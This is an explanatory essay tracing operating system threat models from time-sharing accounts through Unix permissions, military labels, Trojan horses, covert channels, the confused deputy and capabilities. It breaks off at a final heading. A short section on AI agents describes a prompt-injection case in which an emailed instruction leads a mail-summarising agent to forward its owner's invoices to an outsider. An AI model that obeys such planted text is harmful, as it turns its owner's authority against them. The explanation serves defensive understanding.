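# Operating system threat models, from time-sharing to AI agents

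## What a threat model is, and how an operating system decides who may do what

An operating system is the software that runs a computer's other programs and shares memory, files and devices among them. It also provides protection. When a program asks to open a file, switch on a camera or stop another program, the operating system decides whether to allow it.

A threat model is a description of who might do harm and how. An operating system's rules about who may do what depend on whom its designers expected to do harm. On the time-sharing computers of the 1960s and 1970s, where many people worked at terminals attached to one machine, that was another user. When people began running many programs from strangers on personal computers, the programs themselves became the suspected threat. Phones and web browsers later separated each app and each web site from the others. The newest case is the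 AI agent, a program that acts on its owner's files and accounts with its owner's authority but can end up working for somebody else.

### Threat models

A threat model states what a system protects, from whom, and what the attacker can do. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a manual for people who draft internet standards, defines it only by what one assumes the attacker can do to a resource. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a working draft from the consortium that sets web standards, is broader and defines several useful terms. A threat actor is whoever the danger comes from, an asset is anything of value, a vulnerability is a weakness in an asset or its safeguards, and an attack exploits a vulnerability to damage an asset.

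On a university computer where every student has an account, for example, the assets are the students' files, and the threat actor is another student, who can log in and run any program but cannot enter the machine room. File permissions protect the files well against that student, but they do nothing against a thief who pulls out an unencrypted disk and reads it on another machine, because the operating system that enforces the permissions is no longer running.

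A threat model can include a threat without offering a remedy for it. W3C lets standards writers mark a threat as out of scope, or accept it because no reasonable remedy exists at their layer of the system, as long as they document it. According to the *Threat Modeling Project* of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, a threat model usually includes a list of assumptions that people can check or challenge later.

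Those assumptions can go out of date while the machine stays the same. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force computers that held secrets mostly served people with clearance for everything on the machine. Anderson (1972) pointed out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the Air Force, that this policy removed the threat from inside by definition. When the Air Force then wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, the existing systems faced an opponent their designers had never considered, a legitimate user who writes programs to seize control.

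### Principals, processes and the access matrix

People use a computer's resources by starting programs, and each running program, or process, asks the operating system to act on a resource such as a file, a printer, a stretch of memory or another process. The system therefore needs to know on whose behalf a process is asking, and it represents that party as a principal. The glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, defines a principal as "the entity in a computer system to which authorizations are granted" and hence as the unit of accountability.

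On a shared machine a principal usually corresponds to one person. The person proves their identity with a password, and the system attaches the principal's name to every process they start. The match need not be exact. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a user responsible for valuable data who does unrelated work under a second principal, which has no access to that data, because an accident during the work might damage it. They also imagine a database that only a whole committee, acting together as one principal, can change. The authority of a process is the set of actions it can make the system carry out, and in most systems its principal determines that set.

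The label is useful only if a process cannot forge it. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes a simple way to guarantee this. In its idealised design, processes communicate only by messages, and the system puts the sender's number at the front of each one. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The sender cannot change the first number, so the recipient can check who sent the message by comparing that number with the one it expects.

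Lampson then set out permissions as a table, the access matrix. Each row is a domain, his neutral word for anything that can hold its own access rights. Each column is an object, which is anything the system protects. Each cell lists what that domain may do to that object. The matrix below describes an invented machine with two users, Ana and Ben, a backup program that runs under its own principal, and three files.

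| | Ana's letter | Ben's accounts | Backup archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | owner, read, write | read | none |
| Ben | none | owner, read, write | none |
| Backup program | read | read | read, write |

Ana can read Ben's accounts because Ben owns them and has allowed it. Neither user can open the archive, because Ben would then be able to read the copy of Ana's letter stored there. The backup program can read everything but can change only the archive.

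Giving a program its own row was part of the idea from the start. One user can harm another by altering data, reading it, or hogging the machine, and Lampson noted that all these reasons for protection are just as strong when "program" replaces "user". He was thinking of large systems in which an error in one module should not spread to the next, and of commercial programs that a customer could run but not read.

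The matrix changes as people work, so Lampson added rules for editing it. The owner of an object can give any domain access to it. A domain that doesn't own the object can pass on a right only if that right carries a copy flag. Without this rule, nobody could stop an untested program from giving away access to whatever it can reach.

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so storing it whole would waste space. A system can instead keep each column with its resource, as an access-control list. The list for Ben's accounts gives Ana and the backup program read access, and gives Ben ownership and read and write access. Or the system can keep each row with its domain, as a set of capabilities. The backup program has three capabilities, which let it read the letter, read the accounts, and read and write the archive. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket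 that proves its presenter's right to the object it names. A shop clerk who looks for a customer's name among the credit accounts is using an access-control list. A door lock works more like a capability system, since it opens for anyone with a matching key.

Saltzer and Schroeder found that most real systems combined lists and tickets. Such a system checks a list when a process first asks for something, then issues a temporary ticket that a faster mechanism checks at each later use.

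On paper the columns and the rows hold the same information, and many people in the field took the two arrangements to be equivalent. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argued that they come apart once a system is running:

- A capability names a resource and grants the use of it in a single token. Under an access-control list a process can name any file, including files it has no right to open.
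- Somebody has to write the names on the lists and keep them current, so list-based systems in practice lump all of a person's processes together under one account. Capability systems can give each running program its own smaller set of rights.
- With lists, the power to change permissions goes with the resource, usually to its owner. With capabilities, each process manages the rights it holds.

Miller and colleagues favour capabilities partly because an access control list, however it is implemented, cannot combine the name of a resource with the right to use it. Their objection that lists grant rights to whole user accounts applies only to the systems people have built. They acknowledge that Lampson's original scheme would have allowed a list to name individual processes.

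### Checking every request

A matrix protects nothing unless some component consults it. Anderson's report gave the name reference monitor to the idea that a system checks every reference, by any program to any other program, data or device, against a list of what that user or program may do. The component that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. The system must invoke it on every reference.
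3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these to GCOS III, a commercial system of the day that ran on Honeywell's 635 computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not cover every reference. If GCOS III itself is counted as the checker, then the checker and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into the system several times.

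The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. It includes the processor, the firmware, the core of the operating system and any program that can override the rules. A flaw anywhere in it can undo the whole machine's protection, whereas a flaw outside it should expose only what the faulty component could already reach. It may include the entire operating system in a general-purpose system, and the more code it contains, the harder it is to be confident that it works correctly.

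Saltzer and Schroeder conceded that no one knew how to build a system without flaws. They offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious, and presented them as warnings, not absolute rules. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. This is hard to follow because checks take time, which tempts designers to store the results. If Ben withdraws Ana's access while she has his accounts open, the stored result is out of date.

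Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or an error. The backup program in the matrix follows the rule fairly well. If it ran under Ana's name, it could overwrite her letter, which no backup needs to do, and it could not write to the archive.

The principle of fail-safe defaults tells designers to refuse access unless a rule grants it. The argument for it is that users report a rule that wrongly refuses them access, while a rule that wrongly allows access may go unnoticed for years. The other five principles are to keep the mechanism simple (economy of mechanism), not to depend on keeping the design secret (open design), to require two keys where that is feasible (separation of privilege), to share as little machinery as possible among users (least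 common mechanism), and to make protection easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly (psychological acceptability).

Least privilege has proved difficult in ordinary operating systems, partly because of how processes use their authority. When a program on a Unix-like system such as Linux calls open() to read a file, it supplies the file's name but no credential. The system checks whether the user the process runs as may read that file. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to doors that have no keys and open whenever an entitled person walks up. A text editor that Ana starts can therefore open every file Ana can open, not only the one she meant to edit. Ambient authority also makes it easier to create a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority for the attacker.

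### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act on files, programs, accounts or websites. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language. The model chooses an action, and the software around the model carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next action. An agent that runs under its owner's account has the owner's ambient authority unless someone has narrowed it.

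In a prompt injection attack, somebody places text in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. For example, an agent asked to summarize its owner's mail for the day might read a message telling it to forward the owner's invoices to an outside address, and forward them. The attack is possible because the owner's request and the stranger's message both reach the model as text, and the model has no way to tell them apart that is as dependable as Lampson's sender number.

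### Five units of distrust

Systems have added each new unit of distrust without dropping the older ones. A laptop today still separates its users' accounts and also restricts some apps, while its browser separates web origins. An origin is the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port number that a browser uses to tell one site from another.

| Unit of distrust | What needs protection | From whom |
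|---|---|---|
| User | Each person's files, and a fair share of the machine | Other people with accounts on the same computer |
| Downloaded program | The user's files and the system itself | The program's author, often a stranger |
| App | The user's personal data and the data of other apps | The app's developer, or anyone who takes control of the app |
| Web origin | The user's data and logged-in sessions at each site | Other sites open in the same browser |
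| Agent | The user's files, accounts and money | Anyone who can put text in front of the agent, and the agent's own errors |

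## The user as principal on time-sharing systems

Until the early 1960s, a large computer usually ran one person's job at a time. In *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, Walden and Van Vleck (2011) describe how operators at MIT's Computation Center copied decks of punched cards onto tape. A monitor program loaded one job from the tape, and that job controlled the whole machine, including all its memory and every input and output channel. Because only one job ran at a time, a faulty job could not interfere with another user's running program.

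This kept the computer busy but wasted its users' time, because they had to submit a new program repeatedly to get it working. Buying more computers was impractical because an IBM 7094 cost about $3.5 million. MIT had its machine for one eight-hour shift a day, some forty other New England colleges shared another shift, and IBM kept the third.

In November 1961 Fernando Corbató and two colleagues at the centre demonstrated the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS). Its supervisor, a program that stayed in memory permanently, let several people at terminals use the machine at once by interrupting the running user's program, copying it to tape (later to disk) and loading the next user's. By 1965 CTSS had hundreds of registered users from MIT and other colleges, according to Van Vleck's *The History of Electronic Mail* (2026).

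Sharing created dangers that the old routine had mostly avoided. Programs now ran in memory that another user's program had just used, everyone's files sat on the same disk, and all users depended on one supervisor and shared limited machine time.

The centre already told its users apart by the problem number and programmer number on every batch job. A time-sharing system had to identify people at terminals, so it asked for a password. Treating each person as the principal also made sense because people owned files, received allowances of machine time and could be held responsible for misuse. Many people ran the same editor or compiler, so a program's name would not have shown whose files or machine time were being used, or who was responsible.

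### Accounts and passwords on CTSS

Most of the people who broke into CTSS were its own users. In 1962 Allan Scherr, a doctoral student who had run short of machine time, used a punched card to request a printout of the password file and collected the listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Earliest Documented Case of Data Theft Was in 1962*, he also gave the list to some other users so they could get extra time.

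Saltzer's *Case Studies of Protection System Failures* (1975) collected more cases for MIT students. One user noticed that the supervisor did not clear memory before allocating it to a program that requested more. He also knew that an administrative job updated the password file every midnight. His program started just before midnight, repeatedly requested the largest possible amount of memory, and searched what it received for his own password, expecting other users' passwords to be nearby, and he found them there. Another student found an old printout of the user list, including passwords, in a wastebasket.

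The best-known failure involved no attacker. Morris and Thompson (1979) report in *Password Security* that one administrator was editing the password file while another, working in the same directory, was editing the message of the day, which CTSS printed on each terminal at login. The editor always gave its temporary working file the same name, so the two copies collided, and CTSS began printing the password file on the terminal of everyone who logged in.

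Morris, who was using the system at the time, placed this in the early 1960s. Van Vleck, on Multicians, a site about CTSS's successor, dates it to a Friday afternoon in 1965 and adds that a user named Bill Mathews stopped it by deliberately freezing the system. The later date is probably right, because McIlroy (2018), in *Origin of the MOTD file*, recalls that people from Bell Laboratories, where Morris worked, began using CTSS in 1965.

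The designers feared this harm most, because anyone who had seen the password listing could log in as someone else. The system would then open the victim's files to the intruder and record the intruder's actions under the victim's name. Everyone's password had to change at once.

Morris and Thompson concluded that a system should not store its users' passwords in readable form. The Unix system at Bell Laboratories encrypted each password and stored only the result. At login it encrypted whatever the person typed and compared the two. Attackers could still guess passwords, and in a collection of 3,289 that people had chosen freely, 86 per cent were very short, simple or in an available list of words or names. Morris and Thompson therefore made the encryption much slower. They also mixed a random 12-bit number, the salt, into each password, so that an attacker with a large collection of encrypted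 passwords had to do up to 4,096 times as much work to test one guess against all of them.

### Lists and rings in Multics

Multics, which MIT and its partners designed between 1964 and 1967, treated protection as a design goal from the beginning. The earlier CTSS had attached one set of restrictions to each file, which applied to all users. An owner could share a file selectively by letting other people place links to it in their own directories. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, regarded these links as a form of capability and listed their problems. An owner could not withdraw a link without changing the borrower's directory. A person with two links to the same file could have different rights depending on which link they used. Finding out who could read a file required searching every directory on the system.

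Multics gave each file, which it called a segment, an access-control list. Every process carried an unforgeable identifier, such as `Jones.Inventory.a`, that named the person responsible for it, the project they were working on and a compartment chosen at login. An entry on a list had the same parts, with an asterisk for "any", so `*.Inventory.*` with the letters `rw` let everyone on the Inventory project read and write. The system sorted more specific entries to the front and used the first that matched, so an entry refusing access to `Smith.Inventory.*` shut out Smith while the rest of the project kept its access.

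Like most systems of the time, Multics paired its access control lists with a faster check. It copied the user's permissions from the list into a descriptor, a small record that the processor checked on every later reference to the segment. If the owner changed the list, the system immediately updated all the descriptors derived from it.

Descriptors also enforced the rings. Each part of a running computation had a ring number from 0 to 7, and the hardware let it use only descriptors whose number was equal to or higher than its own. The core of the supervisor ran in the lowest-numbered rings. Code in a higher-numbered ring could call into a lower one only at designated entry points, called gates. Ordinary users could build protected subsystems the same way, such as a database program that gave its callers statistics but not the individual records.

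The first weakness on Saltzer's own list is the size of the most protected area of Multics. About 300 of the system's roughly 2,000 program modules ran there, and an error or a deliberately planted trapdoor in any of them could defeat the whole protection scheme. At roughly 200 lines each, they came to about 60,000 lines, too many and too intricate for anyone to check line by line. He blamed the size on an early belief that calls between rings would be slow, haste to get the first version running, and subsystems that nobody had analysed well enough to separate the parts that needed protection from the rest.

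His other major complaint was that protection was hard to use. A user creating a segment had to think about users, projects, modes of access, backup copies, printing and permissions on the directories above it. Defaults handled the ordinary cases, but a user with an unusual requirement could easily grant too much access and not find out until it was too late.

Saltzer ranked nine other problems lower because they were easier to fix. On one type of telephone link, the computer could not tell that a user had hung up during output, and the next caller might take over that user's process. Users chose passwords that were easy to guess, and at least one intruder got into Multics at MIT because a programmer had reused a password from a less secure system. Administrators had more privilege than their work required. Saltzer believed that an attacker could not immediately exploit any of the weaknesses,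 major or minor.

### User numbers and permission bits in Unix

Unix, which could run on hardware costing as little as $40,000, kept the person as the principal but had a much simpler protection scheme. *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, 1974) describes it in a few paragraphs. Each user has a numeric user ID, and each file records its owner's ID and a handful of protection bits. One user, the super-user, is exempt from the usual checks.

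The 1974 article describes seven protection bits. Three control reading, writing and execution by the owner, three control the same actions by everybody else, and the seventh is the set-user-ID bit. Unix had added groups of users before the article appeared. Toomey (2008), in *Early UNIX file permission oddity*, found from surviving source code and manuals that groups existed by August 1973. The November 1973 manual lists the nine permission bits that Unix-like systems still use, three each for the owner, the file's group and all others.

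Suppose Ben, user 102, owns a file called `/usr/ben/ledger`. The file's group is 20 and its permissions are 640. Each digit is the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for execution, so the owner may read and write, members of group 20 may read, and everyone else has no access. Ana is user 101 and belongs to group 20.

1. Ana logs in with her password, and the system starts a process carrying the numbers 101 and 20. The text editor she then starts inherits both.
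2. The editor calls `open`, supplying the file's name and whether it wants to read or write.
3. The kernel, the core of the operating system, follows the name from the root directory through `usr` and `ben` to `ledger`. There it finds an index number that leads to the file's i-node, a record holding the owner, the permission bits and the location of the contents on disk.
4. The kernel compares the numbers on the process with those in the i-node and decides.
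5. If the answer is yes, the editor receives a file descriptor, a small integer that it uses for later reads and writes.

The decision in step 4 took about ten lines of code in the 1973 kernel that Toomey quotes. If the process's user number is 0, the super-user's, the kernel allows the request at once. Otherwise it applies the owner's permissions if the process belongs to the owner, the group's if only the group matches, and everybody else's if neither does.

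| | Editor asks to read | Editor asks to write |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed if Ana were the owner | 400 | 200 |
| User 101 is not 102, so move to the group | 040 | 020 |
| Group 20 matches, so stop there | 040 | 020 |
| Permissions on the file | 640 | 640 |
| Result | allowed | refused |

The kernel's permission check uses the process's user and group IDs, the file's owner and group IDs and permission bits, and the kind of access requested. It does not use the program's name, author or purpose. If Ana ran a game copied from a friend and the game tried to read Ben's ledger, the kernel would run the same check and allow the read.

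The set-user-ID bit, or setuid, lets a program have authority that its user lacks. A process running a file with this bit set takes the user number of the file's owner while the program runs. Ritchie and Thompson give the example of an accounting file that nobody should read or change except through one program. They also describe the command that makes a new directory. Only the super-user may call the underlying system function, so the command belongs to the super-user and has the bit set, and it checks the caller's permission before making the directory. Any user may set the bit on their own programs without asking an administrator. Ritchie (1979) patented the idea in *Protection of data file contents*.

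Setuid is only a partial exception to the rule that the user decides everything. The kernel still checks a user number, but it uses the program owner's instead of the caller's. The scheme also depends on the program to check its caller's requests properly, and a setuid program that doesn't becomes a confused deputy.

### Military systems and labels

On Multics and Unix, the owner of a file decides who may read it. Military secrecy rules don't allow that. An officer who writes a Secret report may not show it to a friend who lacks clearance, even a trusted one. Saltzer and Schroeder call a control discretionary if the file's creator can change it. Under the alternative, later called mandatory control, the organisation attaches a label to the file that the owner cannot relax.

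In 1967 the US Department of Defense, which was buying more and more shared computers, set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. In the Defense Science Board report *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), the task force judged that existing technology could make a system acceptably secure in a closed environment, where every user had clearance and worked at a guarded terminal over protected lines. It concluded that no existing technology could secure a system in an open environment, where people without clearance used unprotected terminals.

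*Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (Weissman, 1969) describes how ADEPT-50, which the System Development Corporation built for an IBM 360, used labels to control access to files. Each file had one of four levels, from Unclassified to Top Secret, and a set of up to sixteen compartments for specially restricted subjects. Users and terminals had levels and compartments too. A session received the lower of the user's and the terminal's levels and only the compartments they shared, so somebody with Top Secret clearance at a Secret terminal worked at Secret. To open a file, the session needed a level at least as high as the file's and all of the file's compartments, and the user had to be on the file's need-to-know list.

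New files also needed labels, and Weissman did not want to rely on people to choose them. ADEPT kept a "high-water mark" for each session, which combined the highest level and all the compartments of the files the session had opened. Each new file received that label. If a user read a Secret file and then typed up a lunch rota in the same session, the rota was labeled Secret. Weissman acknowledged that the method rarely labeled files too low but tended to label them too high late in a session.

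Users could override ADEPT's labels, because a file's owner could change any of the file's access information with a command. The access rule also did not stop a Secret session from writing to an existing Unclassified file, since the high-water mark applied only to new files.

The military variant remained a niche. Its obvious customers could not use ADEPT as intended, because the Department of Defense had not approved it for classified work. The department's security directives at the time of the Ware report prohibited resource-sharing systems altogether, and the report's task force asked it to lift the ban so that people could gain experience. Overhead does not explain the variant's limited use, since Weissman put the controls at about five per cent of the development effort and one or two per cent of processor time.

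*Security Controls for Computer Systems* was classified Confidential, although by its own admission it contained nothing that a well-stocked technical library would lack. Ware (2000), announcing an online edition, wrote that the report stayed classified for nine years and credited it with launching computer security within the department.

The lack of demand elsewhere probably mattered more. Labels are useful to an organisation that has already sorted its documents into levels and investigated its staff, and few universities or companies had done either. Saltzer considered adding controls to Multics that would bind even a file's owner, and thought they would be especially useful to the military, but reported that only a few cases had needed them. One was a teacher who wanted to stop students from using a publicly available program instead of writing their own. Everyone else would have had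 the inconvenience of routine files being marked Secret, with no secrets worth protecting. Mandatory labels reached ordinary Linux machines decades later, through SELinux.

### The program and the person behind it

Weissman described programs as the "active agents" of the user. ADEPT's loader accordingly gave every program the full clearance of the session that started it, and Weissman considered it an advantage that an unclassified text editor could work on highly classified files. Multics, Unix and ADEPT all carefully authenticated the user, then treated whatever a program did as what that user wanted.

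This assumption was reasonable where people knew who had written their software. Ritchie and Thompson listed an assembler, a text editor, compilers for several languages and many smaller programs for Unix, and noted that all of them "were written locally". A user who found something wrong could often go and ask the author. Mistakes did happen, as when a fault in the CTSS editor made a password file public, but people treated them as bugs to fix. Nobody on these systems expected to routinely run software from unknown authors.

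The designers knew that a borrowed program might attack the user who ran it, which was already called a Trojan horse attack. The third part of the Multics identifier was partly meant to guard against this. It would let Jones make his private files accessible to him only in compartment `a`, then log in under compartment `b` to try an unaudited program. The Multics team had not finished this feature by the summer of 1973, and Saltzer suggested running such a program in a less privileged ring instead. Both methods required Jones to suspect the program before he started it. Otherwise, it ran with all his authority.

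## When a program misuses the authority of the person running it

By 1972, published work had described the danger of assuming that a program does only what its user wants. People often confuse three ideas that developed around this danger. A Trojan horse is a program that does something its user did not ask for. The confinement problem is how to let a borrowed program work on data without leaking it. A confused deputy is a non-malicious program that uses its own authority to carry out a stranger's instructions.

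### The Trojan horse

Anderson credited D. J. Edwards with identifying the Trojan horse attack. An attacker offers a system's operators a program so useful that they install it, even though they had no control over its development. A text editor is ideal for this because it has to open people's files to do its job, and it can also copy their contents to a place the attacker can read.

Suppose Ben writes such an editor and Ana uses it on her letter. On a Unix system the requests would go like this:

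1. The editor asks to open Ana's letter. The process carries Ana's user number and she owns the file, so the kernel allows it.
2. The editor asks to create a file in a directory that everyone can use. Ana may do that, so the kernel allows it.
3. The editor copies the letter into the new file and lets everyone read it. The new file belongs to Ana, so she may set its permissions.
4. Ben reads the copy from his own account.

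Ana could have made each of the first three requests herself, on purpose, and the kernel cannot tell the difference.

Anderson saw the attack as aimed at the procedures around a computer, since it can succeed only where people are lax about what software they install. He added that too many places were lax, including some where security seemed very important. He also described a similar attack, in which the attacker sends the operators a doctored update to the operating system. Better access control was not enough to prevent such attacks. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) looked back at a security evaluation of Multics, which was more secure than other systems of its time. They considered the evaluation's demonstration of trap doors and Trojan horses far more important than any single flaw it found.

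An organisation could ban borrowed programs, but Saltzer and Schroeder thought that most could not afford to write or fully audit all their own software. They said that interest in mandatory controls came more from the need to use other people's programs safely than from concern about disobedient staff. In the strict form of the military rules, a process may read only data at or below its own level and write only at or above it, so an editor that has read a Secret letter cannot copy it into an Unclassified file. If Ben has the same clearance as Ana, though, the levels alone do not stop his editor from leaking to him.

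### Confinement and covert channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) assumed that access controls already work. A customer runs a borrowed program, which he called a service, and it can reach only what the customer gives it. Suppose Ana gives a company's tax program a file containing only her income. If the program calculates the tax wrongly, she can use the wrong figures as evidence when she asks for her money back. If it sends her income to the company, she will probably never find out.

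Lampson wanted to prevent such leaks for any program at all, however its author wrote it. He sorted the ways out into these groups:

- Storage channels are places where the system keeps information that the service can write and another program can read. The tax program could save Ana's income in the company's directory, or put it in a temporary file and give the company access.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service's owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill. If the company can choose the last two digits of each bill freely, a bill can carry two digits of Ana's income.
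- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended as a means of communication. The tax program could alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while another of the company's programs watches the machine's performance change.

Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too, and some are hard to spot. One of Lampson's examples, which he credited to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, uses the common rule that no program can write a file while another is reading it. The tax program opens a file for reading to send a 1 and closes it to send a 0. The company's program tries to open the same file for writing, and takes a failure as a 1 and a success as a 0. They use a second file in the same way to signal that a new bit is ready, and a third to confirm that it has arrived. The tax program can send a message of any length this way without writing anything. The system can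 close this channel by giving the tax program its own copy to keep reading whenever another program wants to write the file.

Performance is a harder case. Other programs also affect the machine's speed, so the signal is noisy. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code will still get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero, though the data rate may be very low.

The simplest way to confine a program is to forbid it to call any other program, but that also rules out calls to the operating system, which most useful programs need. Lampson's more practical rule lets a confined program call programs the customer trusts, and confines any others it calls. The customer decides in advance what goes into the remaining channels that could leak information. She can even set the bill, because the service can refuse the job. The system then has to hold the program to a fixed pattern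 of activity by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. This may use a lot of computing resources, and Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

According to a Purdue University lecture, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing the storage and legitimate channels reduces a system's efficiency only slightly, but closing the covert ones seems to slow it down unreasonably. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs does not help much.

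Confinement would not stop every Trojan horse. If Ana gives a confined editor permission to change her letter, the editor can still ruin it.

### Hardy's compiler

The program in the third problem has no hidden purpose. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story from about eleven years earlier that he calls nearly true, with inessential details changed. He was at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and its system protected files much as Unix did.

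Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded in a file called (SYSX)STAT which language features people used. So that it could write this file, Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let a program write any file in its own directory. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One day a user named (SYSX)BILL, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

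1. The user runs the compiler and gives (SYSX)BILL as the file for debugging output. The compiler now has the user's authority as well as its own license.
2. The compiler asks to open (SYSX)STAT for writing. The license covers every file in SYSX, so the system allows it, as Tymshare intended.
3. The compiler asks to open (SYSX)BILL for writing, because that is the name the user gave. The license covers this file too, so the system allows it.
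4. The compiler writes its debugging output over the billing records and destroys them.

In both steps 2 and 3, the system receives a file name and a request to write, and checks whether the process has any authority that covers them. The compiler is working for Tymshare in step 2 and for the user in step 3, but it cannot indicate this in the request. A Unix setuid program would fail in the same way. If the compiler ran under the user number that owns SYSX, the kernel would find that the number matched the owner of both files. Checking only the rights of the person who started the compiler would have saved the billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics.

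Hardy looked for a fix within the compiler and found none. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler could not refuse all such requests. Its programmers could not have told it to refuse SYSX, because that name did not exist when they wrote the code, and some users might have a right to write there. If the compiler refused only (SYSX)BILL, somebody would have to update it whenever another sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare granted the license.

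Tymshare then added a system call that let a program specify which of its two authorities it was using. The compiler could now open the debugging file with the user's authority, so step 3 would fail. But some applications turned out to need more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of authority besides access to files. The rules for opening a file were also getting complicated, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

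He left it as an exercise to show that access-control lists do not solve the problem. For example, if the license is replaced with an entry for the compiler on the list for (SYSX)STAT, and there is no such entry on the list for (SYSX)BILL, the billing records are safe. But a user who gives (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file can still make the compiler overwrite the statistics, since it has permission to write there.

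### Handing over the file instead of its name

In a capability system, Tymshare would install the compiler with a capability for the statistics file and for nothing else in SYSX. The user would give it a second capability, for the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler would write its statistics through the first capability and its debugging output through the second, without needing either file's name.

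A user without the right to write the billing file cannot hand over a capability for it, so step 3 cannot happen. The same is true of the statistics file, which an access-control list could not protect.

Unix can do something similar with file descriptors. In *The Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has only the user's authority, it cannot open the billing file. Unix users rely on the same arrangement whenever they redirect a program's output to a file, because the shell, which reads their commands, opens the file before starting the program.

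Miller and colleagues warn that a program that holds capabilities can still become a confused deputy if it tries them in turn until one works. The program has to keep track of what each capability is for, which is easier when a request to use a file includes the right to use it.

### The argument over capabilities

The idea is older than Hardy's story. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system. In that system, a computation could start another and grant the new one only some of its own capabilities. A debugging tool could therefore run a faulty program without exposing the user's permanent files. Likewise, if Ben's editor held only a capability for Ana's letter, it could damage the letter but would have nowhere to copy it.

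Hardy reported that his group's capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced several separate mechanisms. He had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage. Hardy had a stake in the comparison because he worked for Key Logic, the company behind a capability system called KeyKOS.

Critics had several objections to capabilities, including that they were hard to revoke. If Ana lets Ben read her letter and then changes her mind, an access-control list lets her delete his name. If she gave him a capability instead, he already holds it and may have given copies to others. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that in the simplest capability systems, her only remedy was to destroy the letter, which would also cut off readers she still trusted.

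Miller and colleagues answer with a technique that David Redell described in 1974. Ana creates a forwarder, which passes requests on to the letter, and a revoker, which can turn the forwarder off. She gives Ben the forwarder and keeps the revoker. When she uses the revoker, the forwarder stops working for Ben and anyone he passed it to, though they still hold the capability. This answers the objection if Ana sets it up before she shares the letter. The forwarder adds a step to every access, but KeyKOS and the later system EROS avoid much of the delay by storing the result.

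Boebert raised another objection in 1984, arguing that capabilities could not enforce the military rule against writing secrets to a lower level. In his example, a low-level process stores a capability to write a low-level file in the file itself. A high-level process, which is allowed to read the file, gets the capability and uses it to write secrets there. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can store capabilities as ordinary data. Most capability systems have separate operations for copying capabilities and can refuse to copy them between levels. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro attribute such supposed proofs to analysing only how a system arranges access rights, which leaves out limits that a program can impose, as a forwarder does. These defences do not close covert channels, because even a program with very few capabilities affects how fast the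 machine runs.

Auditing is the stronger objection to capabilities. With access-control lists, an administrator can find out who can open Ana's letter by reading one list. With capabilities, as with the links on CTSS, the administrator may have to search the whole system. Gligor (1979) proposed that the operating system keep a graph of every copy of a capability, in memory that the programs making the copies cannot reach. The graph would support both auditing and revocation, but the system would have to update it constantly. The three myths that Miller and colleagues set out to refute do not include this objection, and lists still have the advantage for auditing. Even so, a list shows only who can open the file directly, so the list on Ana's letter would look normal even after Ben's editor had copied the letter.

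Capabilities are hard to adopt because programs written for Unix ask for files by name and expect to be able to open anything their user can. Developers have to change these programs or build a layer that translates names into capabilities. Hardy thought a system had to be built on capabilities from the start, because some systems that added them to older mechanisms got more of the disadvantages of both than of the advantages. Anyone with a working system and many programs would then have to start again. File descriptors partly avoid this problem. Miller and colleagues consider them nearly equivalent to capabilities, although ordinary file permissions control the sockets that processes use to pass descriptors to each other.

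The USENIX Security conference rejected their paper in 2003, as Miller (2003) told a mailing list in *Notice of New Thread*. On another list in 2015, Jerry Leichter praised it but said that it "cheats a bit", because it extends the model to answer claims that capabilities cannot do something. That criticism is unfair to the paper's reply on revocation, since a forwarder is built from ordinary capabilities and the method was already almost thirty years old. A fairer criticism is that the paper compares access-control lists as people had built them with capability systems at their best. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally proved the paper's basic point that the two arrangements are not equivalent.

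Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog by an advocate of capabilities, says resistance to them comes partly from academic tribalism and partly from engineers' often healthy wariness of new ideas.

### Two questions to ask about any request

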